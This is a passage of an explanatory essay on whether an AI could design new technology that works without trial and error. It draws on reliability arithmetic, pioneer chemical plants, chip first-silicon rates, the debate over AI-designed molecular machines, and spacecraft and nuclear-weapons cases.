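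Amodei's forecasts for infectious disease and cancer therefore seem easier to meet than the one for lifespan. Researchers can see within days whether an antibiotic works, and often within months whether a tumour shrinks. Amodei wrote that reliable markers of ageing would allow much faster experiments and trials. About one in twenty people aged 80 dies each year, so without such markers a ten-year trial could show whether a drug lowers the death rate among people in their eighties, but not that anyone will live to 150.

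## Whether a new technology can work at the first attempt

Where experiments stay slow, an AI could try to design something that works the first time anyone builds it. This is harder than predicting a single quantity such as a band gap, because a prediction that is 5% too high is often still useful, while a new machine may fail completely if one of its parts does.

### Twenty untested steps

Suppose a design has 20 untested steps, each with a 95% chance of working regardless of whether the others work. The chance that all 20 work is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

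| Design | Chance that each step works | Chance that all 20 work |
|---|---|---|
| One route per step | 95% | 36% |
| One route per step, with better predictions | 99% | 82% |
| Two independent 95% routes per step | 99.75% | 95% |

In the last row, a step fails only if both of its routes fail, which happens 0.05² = 0.25% of the time. Adding a backup can therefore raise the design's chance of working more than a large improvement in prediction would.

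Some machines have far more than 20 critical steps. NASA counted 344 single points of failure on the James Webb Space Telescope, items with no backup whose failure could have ruined the mission. For a 90% chance that all 344 would work, each could fail no more than about once in 3,300 attempts. Webb unfolded successfully in space in January 2022, after years of tests in which engineers unfolded its mirror and sunshield on the ground.

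Margins can also make up for poor predictions. Suppose engineers estimate the load on each part with a normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 10%. If they build a part to carry about 16% more than their estimate, it has a 95% chance of holding. With the same estimates, a 30% margin would make the machine heavier but raise that chance to about 99.9%. The chance that 20 such parts all hold would rise from 36% to 97%.

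The steps in a real plan are seldom independent, because many of them usually rely on the same theory. This can make the whole plan more likely to work. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, and there is a 50% chance that the designer's theory is right and a 50% chance that it is slightly wrong. If it is right, every step works. If it is slightly wrong, each step works 90% of the time. Each step then has a 95% chance of working overall, but the chance that all 20 work is 56%, compared with 36% if the steps were independent. Multiplying the 20 probabilities as if they were independent can therefore underestimate a plan's chance of success.

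Shared assumptions also make backups less useful. Suppose the two routes for each step share an assumption that has a 1% chance of being wrong, and both fail if it is. Even if each route still works 95% of the time, the chance that all 20 steps succeed falls from 95% to 79%.

### New factories and new chips

Merrow, Phillips and Myers (1981), in *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants*, measured how much trouble untested steps cause in practice. They studied 43 North American plants from the chemical, oil and minerals industries, most of which used some new technology. For each one, they compared output in the second six months after start-up with the amount the plant was designed to produce. Their best formula was

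output = 85.8 − 9.7N + 0.33B − 4.1W − 17.9S

Output is a percentage of design capacity, and N is the number of steps that no commercial plant had used before. B is the percentage of the equations for heat and material flows that came from measurements at earlier plants instead of theory. W is the difficulty of handling waste, on a scale from 0 to 5, and S is 1 for plants that mainly process solids and 0 for the rest.

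Each new step reduced a plant's output by almost 10 percentage points. Relying entirely on theory for the flow equations, instead of entirely on measurements, reduced it by another 33 points, as much as three or four new steps. The nine plants with no new steps averaged 94% of their design capacity, while the others averaged 66%. Adding steps already proven in other plants caused no measurable loss, and neither did combining proven steps in new ways.

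These plants are old and few, and people designed them, so the formula can't show how well an AI would do. Most of the plants also worked to some extent, though ten produced half their design capacity or less. *Review of Cost Improvement Literature with Emphasis on Synthetic Fuel Facilities* (Hess, 1985) found that innovative plants typically took four or five years to fix basic performance problems.

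Computer chips show that known physics and proven parts aren't always enough to make a new design work at the first attempt. Engineers understand transistors very well and simulate a chip extensively before making it. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* surveyed 320 people working on chip projects, and only 5% reported that the first manufactured version was good enough for production. Siemens EDA put the figure at 14.4% in 2024. Harry Foster of Siemens EDA says in Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* that it was once usually about 30%.

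Siemens EDA sells tools for checking chip designs, so it benefits when companies worry about these failures. Many of the people who answered its survey work on especially complex processors. The survey doesn't establish why the success rate has fallen, but the company suggests that more of the risk now comes from interactions between hardware, software, power and other parts of the system.

Proven parts may have worked better in factories than in chips because chips have far more possible interactions between parts. A design with n parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might interfere with each other. The factories averaged about six main steps, which makes 15 pairs. A design with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs, and a modern chip has billions of transistors. Chip companies can also afford a second version, so some may choose to find the last faults by building the first.

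### One chance to catch a ball

johnswentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Lessons On How To Get Things Right On The First Try*, describe a workshop exercise on this problem. A metal ball will roll down a toy-car ramp and off the end of a table, and participants have to place a cup where it will land. They can measure anything and test parts of the run, but they get only one full attempt.

The last part is easy to calculate. If the ball leaves the ramp horizontally at speed v, from a height H above the floor, it travels

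distance = v × √(2H/g)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The hard part is finding v. A participant who starts from the ball's height h on the ramp might use v = √(2gh), which is right for an object that slides without friction. A solid ball that rolls is about 15% slower, because some of the energy goes into spinning it. In *Lessons On How To Get Things Right On The First Try*, one participant remembers this correction and still misses, after noticing that the ramp bends and deciding to ignore it. Another films the ball, measures its speed at the bottom of the ramp and gets it into the cup without ever working out how the ramp behaves.

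In the comments, johnswentworth estimated an overall success rate of 5% to 15%, and about 50% among people who measured the ball's speed, though only about four had done so. Several readers thought that rolling the ball to the bottom of the ramp was nearly cheating, because it tests almost everything that is in doubt. The measurement works for the same reason, since it replaces the part of the problem that people can't calculate reliably and leaves only well-trusted physics.

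One reader saw the exercise as a metaphor for why an AI probably couldn't design advanced nanotechnology at the first attempt. Another replied that some participants succeed, so a clever enough designer could choose methods that are easy to predict. A third pointed out that the successful participant still needed measurements.

### The dispute over molecular machines

Molecular manufacturing would use molecule-sized machines to build things with atomic precision. Living cells contain molecular machines, but nobody has built an artificial system that can make a wide range of products, and nobody knows whether one would be practical. Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that a powerful enough AI could design such machines from existing knowledge and get them working with little or no trial and error.

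*Contra EY*, a reply posted on LessWrong, argues that this assumption contradicts the history of technology. Lockheed designed and built the P-80 jet in 143 days, but it had decades of experience with aircraft to draw on. The Wright brothers, who had much less, needed four years to build a successful aeroplane, and by the essay's count another 23 years passed before anyone mass-produced one. By the same count, 36 years passed between the first synthetic mRNA and a mass-produced mRNA vaccine.

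These delays are weak evidence about how many experiments an AI would need, because they include years of waiting for money, customers and other inventions. The Wright brothers' work also shows how to avoid full trials. In 1901 they tested about 200 small wing shapes in a homemade wind tunnel, which was far quicker than building 200 gliders. But these tests were still experiments, and the brothers ran them because the published figures for lift had not matched the performance of their earlier gliders.

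titotal examined a plan for molecular machines stage by stage, asking whether an AI could complete each stage within a few tries and with almost no experiments. titotal guessed that the chance of at least one stage being too hard to calculate was above 99%. This is open to the objection about multiplying guesses, since an AI that could calculate the early stages would be more likely to manage the later ones. An AI could also choose an easier plan. titotal accepts that it might, and that experiments could get it past a stage it can't calculate, but expects them to add a lot of time.

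Other critics compare molecular machines with circuit boards. An experienced engineer can often design a board that works the first time, because others have already measured how each chip behaves. Molecular machines have no comparable catalogue of parts. Supporters answer that once an AI understood a few building blocks thoroughly, it could combine them without simulating every atom again. The results from the 43 factories partly support both sides, because new steps caused serious trouble and new combinations of proven steps did not. However, a complex molecular machine might have as many interactions as a chip.

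Yudkowsky mainly replies that people underestimate what can be calculated. He recalls that critics once doubted even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold, and then AlphaFold 2 did it. *Contra EY* objects that AlphaFold predicted one stable shape for each protein and left out its changes of shape and the other molecules attached to it. That objection is partly out of date, because AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with many other molecules. But predicting a shape is only one step towards a machine that moves, withstands its surroundings and does useful work.

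A designer also has more freedom than a scientist studying nature, who has to explain the molecules that exist. The designer can reject any molecule that is hard to predict, and could choose large, stiff, slow-moving parts so that small errors in the chemistry matter less. This margin might allow simpler simulations. But ordinary chemistry would have to produce the first machines, and it may not be able to make the most predictable designs.

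Redundancy works unusually well against some faults at the molecular scale, because chemists can make trillions of copies of a molecule at once. If only one copy in a million forms correctly, a trillion copies still include a million good ones. Redundancy doesn't help with a mistake in the design, because every copy has it.

The If Anyone Builds It website suggests another reply, which is to build for all of the best guesses at once. With ten guesses at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ possible combinations, but the designer doesn't have to examine them all if each step can cope with its own ten possibilities. However, the truth may not be among the ten. If the guesses at each step include the truth 95% of the time, independently of the other steps, the whole design's chance of working is back to 36%.

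A plan could also include its own experiments, such as making thousands of variants at once and keeping the ones that work. Many of these replies are better arguments for needing few successive rounds of experiments than for needing none. The critics have the stronger case on parts that nobody has made or measured, but they haven't shown that learning about those parts must take decades.

### A landing that nobody could rehearse

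Engineers sometimes have to succeed without a full trial. NASA couldn't rehearse the whole landing of its Curiosity rover on Earth, where gravity is stronger than on Mars and the air is far thicker. In August 2012, the 900-kilogram rover landed successfully by a method nobody had used before, in which a platform held up by rockets lowered it to the Martian surface on cords.

Curiosity's first full landing attempt relied on decades of earlier flights, and engineers had already tested much of the system in pieces. They opened the parachute in one of the world's largest wind tunnels and flew the landing radar on a helicopter and a jet. The shape of the heat shield and the basic design of the engines came from the Viking landers, which reached Mars in 1976. Engineers also simulated the landing many thousands of times with different winds, air densities and equipment errors.

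Component tests can miss a fault that appears only when the parts work together. NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander in 1999. Investigators concluded that the jolt of the legs unfolding had most likely made the leg sensors register a touchdown, causing the software to shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. Engineers had tested the unfolding legs, but with the sensors wired incorrectly, and they didn't repeat the test after correcting the wiring.

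Spacecraft designers can also leave room to fix mistakes later. In 1991, while the Galileo probe was on its way to Jupiter, its main antenna failed to open fully. Engineers sent the probe new software so that it could compress its data and transmit through a much slower antenna, and the mission still achieved about 70% of its scientific goals. Yudkowsky and Soares make the related point that engineers give probes general-purpose instruments so that new experiments don't require a new spacecraft.

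### Rockets that fail and rockets that can't

SpaceX has developed its Starship rocket by flying it and changing the design after failures. It first tested the engines on stands and flew prototypes of the upper stage at low altitude. The first flight of the full rocket, in April 2023, ended in an explosion. By the 12th, in May 2026, the company had spent more than $15 billion on the project, according to The Spokesman-Review's *SpaceX’s upgraded Starship V3 completes debut test flight from Texas* (2026). One of the upper stage's six engines failed on that flight, but the other five kept it on course.

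SpaceX launched Starship's 15th flight on 13 November 2026 and planned for it to last 22 hours, according to *SpaceX launches Starship on ambitious 22-hour Flight 15 test* (2026). PBS News' *SpaceX’s Starship returns from orbit and is captured by launch pad arms* (2026) reports that the launch tower caught the upper stage for the first time, but that the booster had exploded soon after liftoff. SpaceX had caught boosters on earlier flights, so a step that has worked before can still fail. The 15 flights came about three months apart on average, a long wait for a project whose basic physics is well known.

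The Space Shuttle carried two astronauts on its first trip to orbit, in April 1981, so NASA couldn't plan to learn from a crash. It had fired the main engines on the ground for more than 100,000 seconds and released a test version from an aeroplane to practise landing. Even so, its wind-tunnel tests and calculations gave the wrong forces on the Shuttle at very high speed. A control flap at the back had to tilt about twice as far as engineers had predicted to keep the nose at the right angle, and the Shuttle landed safely because the flap could tilt even further.

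### Nuclear weapons without nuclear tests

The United States carried out 1,054 nuclear tests between 1945 and September 1992, and has certified its weapons without explosive tests since then. Each year scientists take some weapons apart to look for signs of ageing and test the non-nuclear parts. They also experiment with nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. They compare supercomputer simulations with these results and with records of past explosions. The heads of the weapons laboratories then report whether they see any need to resume explosive tests.

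This is a good example of simulation replacing full trials, but the weapons aren't a new technology. The laboratories have generally kept them close to designs the country had already exploded, because they have the most reason to trust their simulations of those designs. The programme also isn't a proven success like Curiosity, since nobody has checked a certified weapon by setting it off.

The old tests included some serious surprises. A reader of johnswentworth and Lorell's exercise cited Castle Bravo, a 1954 test that was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers had predicted, because they had overlooked the contribution of one nuclear reaction. Any simulation based on what the designers believed would have missed this error, however fast the computer. The same is true of the unknown failures that Lee describes.

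### What the successful cases had in common

Curiosity, the Shuttle and the certified weapons all relied on physics studied for decades. Most of their parts had passed separate tests, often in conditions close to real use. Engineers also left margins for error, as with the Shuttle's flap. Starship also relied on well-studied physics and mostly tested parts, but SpaceX could accept losing rockets, so it had less need to get everything right before flying.

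Molecular machines would share the first advantage, since physicists know the laws that govern atoms in ordinary matter, though they can't solve the equations exactly for large systems. But most of the parts would be new, and nobody knows how much margin a molecular design can have. An AI could improve its chances by measuring the new parts in a few large batches before anyone built the whole machine, as the Wright brothers did with their wings.
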